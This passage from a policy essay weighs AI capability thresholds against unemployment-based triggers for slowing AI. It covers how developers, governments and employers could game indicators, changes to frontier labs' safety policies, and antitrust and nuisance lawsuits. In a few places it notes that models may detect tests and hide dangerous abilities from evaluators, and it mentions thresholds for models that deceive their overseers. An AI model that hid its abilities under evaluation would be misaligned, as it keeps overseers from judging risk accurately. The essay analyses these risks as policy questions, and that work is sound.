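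This difference supports Sarma and colleagues, who would match the timing of each policy to the type of risk. They argue that security measures should respond to demonstrated capabilities and assume that AI will advance quickly, because being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon. For jobs, they argue that governments can wait for observed effects before adopting policies, provided they build the systems for benefits and retraining years ahead. They acknowledge that this approach assumes disruption will be gradual and could fail if AI suddenly automated a broad range of office work.

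Some harm to workers is also hard to repair, especially at the start of a career. A study of Canadian men found that those who graduated in a recession initially earned about 9% less, and that the gap took about ten years to close. A payment in 2030 could replace the income a graduate lost in 2027, but not the experience. For young workers, it may be worth acting on hiring data despite the false alarms, if the first response is mild and easy to withdraw. Anthropic's lowest tier includes tax credits for retaining staff, which would fit if the government extended them to new hires.

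## Who could manipulate the indicators?

A tax credit for hiring young people would reward a firm for every new hire it reports, including people it would have hired anyway. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers use them to control something. The more familiar version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A developer that only wants to know what its model can do has good reason to test it well, but once a high score can delay a product, the developer also has a reason to hope for a low one.

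A developer gains from manipulating a test if

value of the avoided delay > cost of manipulation + (chance of exposure × penalty).

Suppose a month's delay would cost a developer $500 million, and manipulating an indicator to avoid the delay would cost almost nothing and carry a 10% chance of exposure. The penalty would have to exceed $5 billion to remove the incentive. California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million for each materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Lawsuits, resignations and lost customers could cost the developer much more, but it can't know in advance how much.

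### Weak tests and generous readings

The easiest way for a developer to avoid triggering a threshold is to stop testing before it finds a dangerous ability, which it can do if it sets its own timetable. In April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work faster, and nobody showed that the shorter reviews had missed a dangerous ability. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so even an honest developer can get a falsely reassuring result.

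A developer can also describe a borderline result in the way that suits it. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the threshold in its policy. It expressed less certainty in the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. However, Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, and most of the METR researchers involved also leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

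Anthropic then changed its position within three weeks, in successive filings for its stock-market listing. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, and deleted a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded it. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

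Anthropic does not seem to be hiding a result, since it could have argued about the threshold for months. But a company about to sell shares has mixed motives. Fast progress may attract investors, and the law punishes companies that mislead them. The wording also leaves Anthropic some freedom over what follows. Its policy requires a full outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic based its November finding on future models, and had written a day earlier that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. It could therefore accept that it had met the threshold before it had any model to which the review requirement applied.

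### Rewriting the threshold

A developer that controls its own policy can change the rule instead of the result. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a record of the changes:

- **October 2024.** Autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and gain resources without help, no longer led automatically to stricter safeguards. Anthropic explained that the abilities it had first had in mind did not need them. It also dropped a fixed safety buffer and allowed six months of improvements to a model, instead of three, between full assessments, because frequent tests had left less time for thorough ones. The same version added Anthropic's first threshold for AI research.
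- **May 2025.** Anthropic decided that one of its security standards did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users, not from a few employees. Eight days later, it applied that standard to a model for the first time.
- **February 2026.** Along with the promise to pause, Anthropic dropped the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Under the old policy, a model that reached it would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.
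- **July 2026.** Anthropic narrowed the remaining research threshold. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace because the easy discoveries had run out, and AI brought it back to the old pace. AI would have doubled the speed of research, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met. It wants the threshold to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace is not evidence of that.

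The July change took effect a week before the date for which Anthropic assessed its models in the August report. This timing is weak evidence of manipulation, because an honest company also finds the faults in a definition when it has to apply it. The direction of the changes is more informative. In 2026, most of the changes that clearly tightened the policy concerned oversight and disclosure, such as letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews. The most important change to what Anthropic must do at a threshold loosened the policy by ending the promise to pause.

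Anthropic gave three reasons for the February rewrite. First, its tests could no longer show that the biological risk was low, but they could not show that it was high either, which made a weak case for asking others to act. Second, politicians had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, such as protecting a model from the most capable intelligence agencies. Williams and Freund report a further argument that applies Goodhart's law. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could bring very costly safeguards or a pause.

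That argument is sound, but if a company loses nothing by crossing a threshold, its report may be truthful and will not slow anything down. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more positively, because they prefer an open retreat to a promise that the company would have broken.

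OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also changed which dangers count:

| | Dangers that lost their own threshold | What the company may do if rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Autonomous replication; nuclear and radiological weapons; AI that replaces an entry-level researcher | Go ahead without the stricter protections it recommends for the industry |
| OpenAI | Autonomous replication; nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion | Adjust its requirements, under stated conditions |
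| Google DeepMind | Autonomous replication | Decide how much of its framework to adopt |

In April 2025, OpenAI limited its main categories to dangers that it considered plausible, measurable, severe, new and hard to reverse. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that OpenAI had made its mandatory tests for disinformation voluntary, although researchers had found chatbots highly persuasive. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judges that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", and also notes that it specifies almost nothing about the tests themselves. In February 2025, DeepMind replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with levels for models that might deceive the people overseeing them. All three companies dropped autonomous replication as a separate threshold within about six months. They may have learned the same lesson, but outsiders who had relied on that threshold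 could no longer use it at any of the three.

### Clauses about rivals

The last column of the table describes another way to avoid a threshold's restrictions. Anthropic's first policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened this to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Since February 2026, the stricter duties have applied only if Anthropic has strong evidence about its rivals, such as "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a similar model. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell, so a secretive rival can keep the stricter duties from applying.

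OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that overall risk does not rise meaningfully. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, saw the new framework as part of a race to the bottom. DeepMind has the loosest clause, writing in 2025 that its adoption of the framework may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar protocols.

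The companies have a serious reason for these clauses. An Anthropic executive, quoted by Semafor, saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". But if three companies each have such a clause, one careless release could give the other two an excuse to relax their own rules, and each company judges for itself whether the excuse is good enough. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment is the best protection among the three, because outsiders would at least know that the rule had changed.

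### Governments and labour statistics

A government may want unemployment to look low before an election, or may not want a trigger to slow an industry it hopes will outcompete China's. It can interfere with the indicators in several ways, most of them legal.

On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. Hours later, President Trump dismissed the head of the bureau, Erika McEntarfer, and said without evidence that the figures had been rigged. The bureau revises its estimates every month as late replies arrive from employers. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless.

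The dismissal shows that the agency was under pressure, but not that anyone altered a figure before or after it. In September the bureau published a further revision showing that the economy had lost jobs in June, which a compliant agency would probably not have chosen to announce. The pressure still matters for a trigger, because a future head of the bureau knows that an unwelcome number can lead to dismissal. That person might delay a report or approve a more flattering method without falsifying anything.

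Argentina's government has manipulated its official inflation figures. In 2007 it replaced the officials responsible for the consumer price index. For years afterwards, official inflation was around 10% while private economists and some provinces estimated well over 20%. The government fined economists who published their own estimates. People could detect the manipulation because other sources also measured inflation, but the International Monetary Fund did not censure the country for its inaccurate data until 2013.

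A government can also fail to collect the data. During the US shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025, the October household survey did not take place. The bureau could not reliably ask people about October weeks later, so it never published an unemployment rate for that month, the first gap since the series began in 1948. Congress and the president were fighting over spending, and there is no sign that either side wanted to hide unemployment. But a rule that depends on a three-month average cannot be applied when a month is missing unless it specifies how to handle the gap.

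A rule could require officials to substitute an estimate from a named independent source when official figures are missing. During the shutdown, for example, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago estimated October's unemployment rate at about 4.4%, partly from private data. A stricter rule would treat two missing months in a row as if unemployment had reached the threshold, so a government would gain nothing by withholding the figures. This would risk a false alarm during an ordinary budget dispute.

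Underfunding is slower and harder to notice. In 2025 the bureau stopped collecting prices in three cities because it lacked resources. The share of households that answer the employment survey has fallen from about 90% in the early 2010s to under 70%, mainly because people are less willing to respond. A government could let the indicator get worse without issuing an order, by not paying for more interviewers.

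### Employers and the reasons for layoffs

A single employer can hardly move the national unemployment rate. Walmart, the largest private employer in the US, has about 1.6 million workers there. If it dismissed a tenth of them and none found another job, the rate would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points. But employers have great influence over the reported number of job losses caused by AI, because they are usually the ones who say why they cut a job.

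At present, many companies have a reason to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts. A chief executive can sound modern by blaming AI and avoid seeming careless for having hired too many people. Block, a payments company whose workforce had roughly tripled during the pandemic boom, credited AI when it cut about 4,000 jobs in February 2026, and its share price rose sharply. In October 2025, Amazon announced 14,000 job cuts in a message that stressed how transformative AI was. Days later, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now" and attributed them to company culture.

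US employers cited AI for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million job cuts they announced in 2025, or under 5%, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts announced layoffs. The figure is based on the reasons employers gave, so it doesn't show how many cuts AI actually caused.

Employers have the opposite incentive when they report to a regulator. Since March 2025, New York's form for notifying the state of mass layoffs has included a checkbox for whether automation or new technology was a cause. By early 2026, none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed notices, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had ticked it. AI may have caused none of those layoffs. But if employers are reluctant to tick the box when they risk only bad publicity, they would be more reluctant if doing so could trigger limits or taxes on AI.

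A firm can also cut jobs without having to explain a layoff, by not replacing workers who leave. If 12% of a firm's 10,000 employees leave each year and it replaces none of them, it loses 1,200 positions in a year and files no notice. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require large companies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had left unfilled because of it. This would cover more than layoffs, but employers would still decide what counts as "because of AI".

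It would be safer to collect facts that employers cannot easily reinterpret. US employers already report each worker's wages to state unemployment-insurance offices every quarter, and a false report would conflict with the worker's payslips. If the reports also listed occupations, which most states do not now require, a statistical agency could make its own estimate of AI's effect by comparing jobs exposed to AI with other jobs. Employers could still change job titles, but they would have to do so consistently for thousands of people.

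### Evaluators, auditors and other sources of data

METR's recent assessment of Anthropic is the best test so far of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access similar to employees'. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They found that the public report had understated how much Anthropic's model development had sped up, which no outsider could have shown from that report alone.

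The arrangement still depended on Anthropic's consent. The company could refuse individual requests and redact private information. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose that there were redactions. According to Brinsa, METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask for access to the unreleased models. Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that the details could help other developers, would not apply to a government body with a legal right to see everything and a duty to keep it secret.

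Outside auditors are another proposed safeguard. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, calls for steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, according to Amodei. On 3 December, Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against.

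The companies will also hire their own auditors. Financial auditing has long had this problem. Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001, earned more from Enron for consulting than for the audit. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning auditors and paying them from a fee on all developers. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers bar anyone with a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with its staff, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice.

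Auditors are better at checking whether a company followed its rules than whether the rules are any good. For example, Anthropic published a safety goal of building an internal system that found at least as many ways around its safeguards as outsiders did through its bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October, nearly three months early. A company could reach such a target by improving its own system or by making the bounty less attractive. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did the latter, but an auditor who only compared the two totals would not notice if it had. An auditor also would not stop a company from rewriting a threshold. To address this, a law could apply any looser definition only to models whose training began after the company published it.

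For unemployment, the equivalent safeguard is an independent statistical agency whose head the president can remove only for misconduct, with a budget set several years ahead and a fixed publication calendar. Other sources of data add protection. If three sources each had an independent 10% chance of being wrong because of manipulation, the chance that at least two were wrong would be 2.8%. In practice the sources are not independent. Private payroll companies adjust their figures to match official counts, so a corrupted official count would eventually distort theirs too.

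### Who could falsify what, and at what cost

| | Capability test | Unemployment rate | Layoffs attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Cheap while it runs its own tests | Practically impossible | Possible only for its own staff |
| Government | Possible if it controls the testers | Technically easy, but hard to conceal for long | Possible through definitions and reporting rules |
| Employer | No access | Practically impossible | Very cheap |

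The unemployment rate is the hardest of the three indicators to falsify, mainly because so many people could notice. Many career staff handle the data, outside researchers can download the anonymised records, and a false rate would soon be inconsistent with benefit claims and tax receipts. The survey's size is less of an obstacle. Once non-respondents are excluded, it covers roughly 50,000 people in the labour force, so changing about 100 answers would shift the national rate by 0.2 points. A government that wanted to stop a trigger from firing would find it safer to delay the report than to falsify the rate.

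A capability result is much easier to distort, because a few people at one company may choose the tests, the budget and the wording. Distortion becomes much harder if embedded evaluators can run their own tests and publish what they find without the company's permission. Layoffs attributed to AI are the easiest indicator to falsify and the hardest to check. This is a problem for a rule like Anthropic's, which has to distinguish job losses caused by AI from those caused by an ordinary recession. A government would do better to base that judgement on wage and occupation records than on employers' explanations.

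## Who has the right to set the trigger?

Even if nobody manipulates an indicator, people can object that whoever chose it had no right to choose for them. A neighbour may judge correctly that your house is unsafe, but only an official with legal powers can order you to leave it. Legitimacy, the right to make rules that other people have to follow, usually rests on some mix of three things:

- **Good results.** The rule prevents more harm than it causes.
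- **Fair procedure.** A body with the authority to make the rule does so openly, applies it equally and lets people challenge its decisions.
- **Consent.** The people who live with the rule have agreed to it, directly or through representatives they can replace.

A trigger can lead to a good result without a fair procedure or the consent of the people it affects. For example, a company might secretly hold back a model that would have caused a disaster, giving outsiders no say in the decision. A fair procedure and consent don't guarantee a good result either. If a parliament debates an unemployment rule for a year and passes it by a large majority, the rule may still do more harm than good.

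| | Capability threshold | Absorption indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Good results | Could prevent deaths on a huge scale, if the tests are right | Could give workers time to adapt, while others wait longer for AI's benefits |
| Fair procedure | Weak while companies write and apply the rules themselves | Stronger, if a legislature sets the rule and uses official statistics |
| Consent | Nearly everyone wants protection from mass harm, but few have had a say in how much risk to accept | Voters can decide for their own country, but not for people abroad |

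### Preventing harm to others

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Capability thresholds fit this principle well because they are meant to protect people who never agreed to the risk, such as those who would die in an epidemic that a terrorist started with an AI's help. Governments license aircraft and nuclear plants on the same grounds, and seldom put the safety margins to a public vote.

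Making companies pay for the damage afterwards would not be enough. Four nonprofits that sued the main AI companies in November point to Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, it could lose only what it has, so other people would bear nine-tenths of the loss.

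This is a strong case for having a threshold, but it doesn't establish where the threshold should be. Imagine a model that would save 50,000 lives a year but has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 100 million people. On average it would kill 10,000 people a year, fewer than it would save, yet many people would still refuse the risk. Experts can estimate the risk, but they have no special authority to decide whether everyone else should accept it. AI companies now make most of these decisions.

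### Karpf's criticism and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Critics of Anthropic's plans fear a version in which the industry designs the regulation from the start. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei wants the government to require all companies to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

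Karpf is especially critical of embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and expects that an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that would eventually apply for a job there. METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, which removes one conflict of interest, but its staff could still hope to work for Anthropic later.

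Testing rules can also keep out rivals. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it, while a start-up with $60 million would spend a third. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for lighter rules for small companies that are not at the frontier. A compute threshold would exempt most of them, but a start-up that was catching up would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor.

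Amodei has a good answer to the charge of self-regulation. The September essay already called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies, and the November essay, published ten weeks after Karpf's article, asked for a law. Amodei also asks that companies remain liable for harm and invites individual states to set stricter rules, which a company that wanted to write its own rules would be unlikely to do. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with him on liability and stricter state rules, though he thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low.

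A rule can also be right even if a company that supports it stands to gain. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came to support international limits on them in the 1980s, when it expected to profit from substitutes. The limits worked. Still, somebody other than the company should check the details of such a rule.

Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes it easier for a leading company to slow down, but it could keep a company in fifth place from moving up.

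Companies influence the trigger by choosing which dangers it covers. Anthropic's June plan covers four, which do not include job loss or harm to children. The companies also control much of the evidence. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission that, however long Anthropic's risk reports get, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A legislature could reduce this influence by listing the dangers itself after public hearings and leaving a technical agency to write the tests.

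### May people decide how fast their working lives change?

Mill's principle gives much less support to triggers based on job loss. He thought people who lose out in fair competition are harmed but have no right to protection from it. If a better bakery opens next door and takes a baker's customers, nobody has wronged the baker.

The case for absorption indicators therefore depends more on consent. Voters decide many of the rules firms compete under, and those rules can reasonably cover the speed of change. A 1988 US law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. Rich countries phased out their quotas on imported textiles over the ten years to 2005, partly to give their own textile workers time to adjust. Amodei argues more broadly in the September essay that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". Polls suggest that most Americans would like AI to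 develop more slowly, although polls don't decide policy.

The quotas also illustrate the main objection. They protected workers in rich countries, but they raised clothing prices for shoppers and limited what factories in poorer countries could sell. A rule that slowed AI to protect jobs could likewise harm people who had no part in causing the problem.

Patients might lose the most from a slowdown. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year worldwide. If a slowdown delayed by six months a treatment that would prevent just 1% of those deaths, about 50,000 more people would die. Governments can also easily overlook these patients, because they may never find out that a treatment could have arrived in time, whereas an office worker who loses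 a job can complain to a member of parliament.

The strength of this objection depends on what the trigger slows. Anthropic's 10% rule would limit how quickly firms replace their staff, so a laboratory could still use AI to look for drugs. Hospitals might have to keep administrative staff they no longer needed, which would leave less money for nurses, but a legislature could make exceptions. Slowing AI development over job losses would be much harder to justify, because it would delay the better models that medical researchers are waiting for.

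### One country's unemployment rate

The same distinction matters for fairness between countries. The US labour force is less than 5% of the world's. If US unemployment reached 10% and the government stopped companies from training better models, people everywhere would have to wait for them. Low-income countries have about a tenth as many doctors per person as the United States, so an AI that gave reliable medical advice could help many patients there and displace few doctors. Those patients do not vote in US elections. A limit on how fast US employers replace workers with AI would affect them far less, because a clinic in Malawi could keep using the newest model.

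The US unemployment rate also leaves out foreign workers who lose their jobs. If American companies used AI to replace call-centre staff in the Philippines, unemployment could rise sharply in Manila without changing the US rate.

A US capability threshold can protect people abroad, because epidemics and cyberattacks cross borders, but those people have no say in where the threshold is set or how officials apply it. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, users in other countries lost access because of what Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, calls "undefined national security concerns".

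A treaty could give more countries a voice. Goldstein thinks a global pause cannot be achieved without China and that China is unlikely to agree. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, also doubts that the United States can do enough alone, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowing, much longer than the US lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. This gives results priority over consent, though other countries would have a chance to agree on how the pause continued. An agreement between only the United States and China would still leave out more than three-quarters of the world's people.

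### Have companies broken the law by agreeing to slow down?

Several court cases from 2026 are about who may decide the pace of AI. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes their subscriptions less valuable. They are suing under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain trade, and want triple damages and a court order (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

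The plaintiffs rely on public statements and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow down, and the favourable replies from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as acceptance. An OpenAI executive then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and DeepMind for several weeks. This is good evidence that the companies talked, but weaker evidence of an illegal agreement, because executives can support a slower pace in public without committing their companies to anything specific.

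The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing among themselves, without a decision by Congress or a regulator, on how fast a whole industry should improve its products. They accept that each company may slow down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*) and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They also do not claim that the fears about safety are fake.

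An older case supports them. The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled that this was no defence, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and the engineers could not overrule it. AI companies could reply that they want common safety standards, not fixed prices, but a court might still be reluctant to let them decide that competition is too dangerous.

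Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a much larger request, for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. By "moat-digging", the administration meant that the exemption would keep rivals out. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies were sincere in asking for both regulation and an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

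Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks existing law allows more joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. But a review letter covers only what the department will do, so subscribers could still sue.

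Legally, the safest way to set a capability threshold is for each company to write its own or for a government to set one for all of them. A company that promises to slow down if its rivals do takes more legal risk, because a court could see the promise as an offer to them.

### Can a court order companies to stop?

Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco on 12 November. They want the court to bar further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) quotes their argument that no industry has "the right to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products". The article also describes two sets of lawsuits by US states.

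| Who sued | Whom | What they want the court to order |
|---|---|---|
| Four subscribers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI | An end to the alleged agreement to slow down |
| Four nonprofits | The same companies and Meta | No further development of the most advanced models |
| Florida | OpenAI | No new models without outside oversight |
| Eight other states | OpenAI | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they share human values |

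The subscribers and the nonprofits want almost opposite things from the same companies. A company could satisfy both by stopping alone, but companies say competition prevents this. A law that slowed all the companies would avoid the conflict.

The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the public at large. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they list five practices they consider unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, developing superintelligence, and releasing systems that can escape their developers' control. If a judge accepted the list, the court would set capability thresholds for the whole industry without a vote in any legislature.

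Courts are better suited to enforcing a threshold than to setting one. Judges are independent of the companies, hear both sides and give public reasons. But they are badly placed to decide how much risk a society should accept for the sake of better medicine or cheaper services, because the people who would lose those benefits are not in the courtroom.

### Secret thresholds

Governments can fail on procedure too. In early November the US administration was refusing to disclose information about its framework for reviewing models before release, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). If a threshold is secret, developers cannot prepare for it and voters cannot judge whether officials apply it equally to friendly and critical companies.

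Some secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its test questions, developers could train models to pass them, and a detailed account of a biological danger might help an attacker. But driving examiners keep the route secret and still publish the standard for passing. The US government could similarly publish which dangers it tests for, what level of risk stops a release, which official decides and how to appeal.

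### Deciding in advance or in a crisis

A rule that a legislature makes in advance is more likely to be fair than one made in a crisis. Lawmakers do not yet know which company will cross the threshold first, so they are less able to favour one. They also have time to hear from people who would lose from a slowdown. In a crisis, officials act quickly on poor information, and their measures can last long after the danger has passed. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 is still in effect because each later president has renewed it.

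Consent given in advance is weaker in one way, because people who agreed in 2026 to slow AI if unemployment reached 10% might feel differently in 2030, when they know which jobs have disappeared and which diseases AI can treat. Early rules also tend to reflect the views of whoever was paying attention when they were written, which in AI has often been the companies. For both reasons, someone has to be able to overrule the trigger.

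An ordinary vote of the legislature should be enough to cancel or suspend a slowdown triggered by a rule about jobs. The rule's authority comes mainly from the voters' consent, which they can withdraw. A government can also repair much of the harm from ending the slowdown too early by compensating people for lost income.

Overruling a capability threshold should be harder than overruling a trigger based on society's ability to adapt. A country's voters can accept risks only for themselves, and an epidemic could spread to other countries. A mistake might also be irreversible. A regulator could therefore have the power to stop a model immediately, and the model would stay on hold while the developer appealed to a court. The court would check whether the model had crossed the threshold and whether officials had treated the developer fairly.

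To keep the regulator from holding a model back indefinitely, the order could lapse after 60 days unless the legislature extended it. US law sets a similar limit on military action that Congress has not authorised, though presidents have often found ways around it. A lapse caused only by legislative deadlock would be dangerous, so the law could let the regulator renew the order once if independent testers confirmed the danger. The company whose model is on hold should not be able to end the slowdown, however good its tests are.

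## Can the two kinds of trigger be combined coherently?

Voters may want an easy way to cancel a slowdown over jobs and a much harder way to cancel one over a dangerous model. They can have both only if the law keeps the two slowdowns separate. A hybrid scheme, meaning a set of rules that uses both capability thresholds and absorption indicators, is coherent if it meets three conditions:

- Each trigger leads to a slowing action that reduces the harm it detects.
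- The rules never require opposite actions at the same time.
- People can meet each release condition, and can tell when they have met it.

### "Either" rules and "both" rules

The two simplest ways to combine two triggers are to slow AI when either indicator reaches its threshold, or only when both do. Suppose a regulator uses two independent tests for one danger, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Test A misses 20% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. Test B misses 40% and raises a false alarm for 15%.

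A rule that slows AI when either trigger fires misses a dangerous model only if both triggers miss it, but it raises a false alarm if even one trigger fires for a safe model. Requiring both triggers to fire makes false alarms less likely, but a dangerous model gets through if either trigger misses it.

| | Dangerous models missed | False alarms among safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Test A alone | 20% | 10% |
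| Test B alone | 40% | 15% |
| Either | 0.20 × 0.40 = 8% | 1 − 0.90 × 0.85 = 23.5% |
| Both | 1 − 0.80 × 0.60 = 52% | 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5% |

Which rule is better depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm each kind of error does. If ten models in every hundred are dangerous, the "either" rule catches 4.4 more of them than the "both" rule but also stops 19.8 more safe ones. It is therefore better if missing a dangerous model does more than 4.5 times as much harm as stopping a safe one, which is surely true of biological weapons.

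Real tests are rarely independent. A model that recognises when it is being tested might hide its ability from both tests. In the worst case, the "either" rule would miss 20% of dangerous models, the same share as test A alone.

This arithmetic works only for two indicators of the same danger. Unemployment doesn't indicate whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. Suppose a government slowed AI only when test A found a dangerous model and unemployment was at least 10%. If unemployment were that high 5% of the time, for unrelated reasons, the rule would catch 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% of dangerous models. The government wouldn't respond to a model that helps terrorists while unemployment was below 10%. It also wouldn't slow AI to help displaced workers until test A found a dangerous model.

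An "either" rule avoids that mistake, but it still uses the same action for two different harms. If the action is a halt to training, a wave of layoffs would stop work even on harmless models. If it is a limit on how fast firms replace staff, a warning about a pathogen would slow layoffs without reducing the risk from the pathogen.

### The lever problem

A trigger can detect a harm correctly and still lead to an action that does little about it. Suppose models already on sale will displace 6 million workers over the next five years, and models that companies have yet to train will displace another 2 million. Even a complete halt to training would save at most 2 million of those 8 million jobs.

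A rollout slowdown has the opposite weakness. As the break-in at Hugging Face showed, a model can do harm before anyone releases it.

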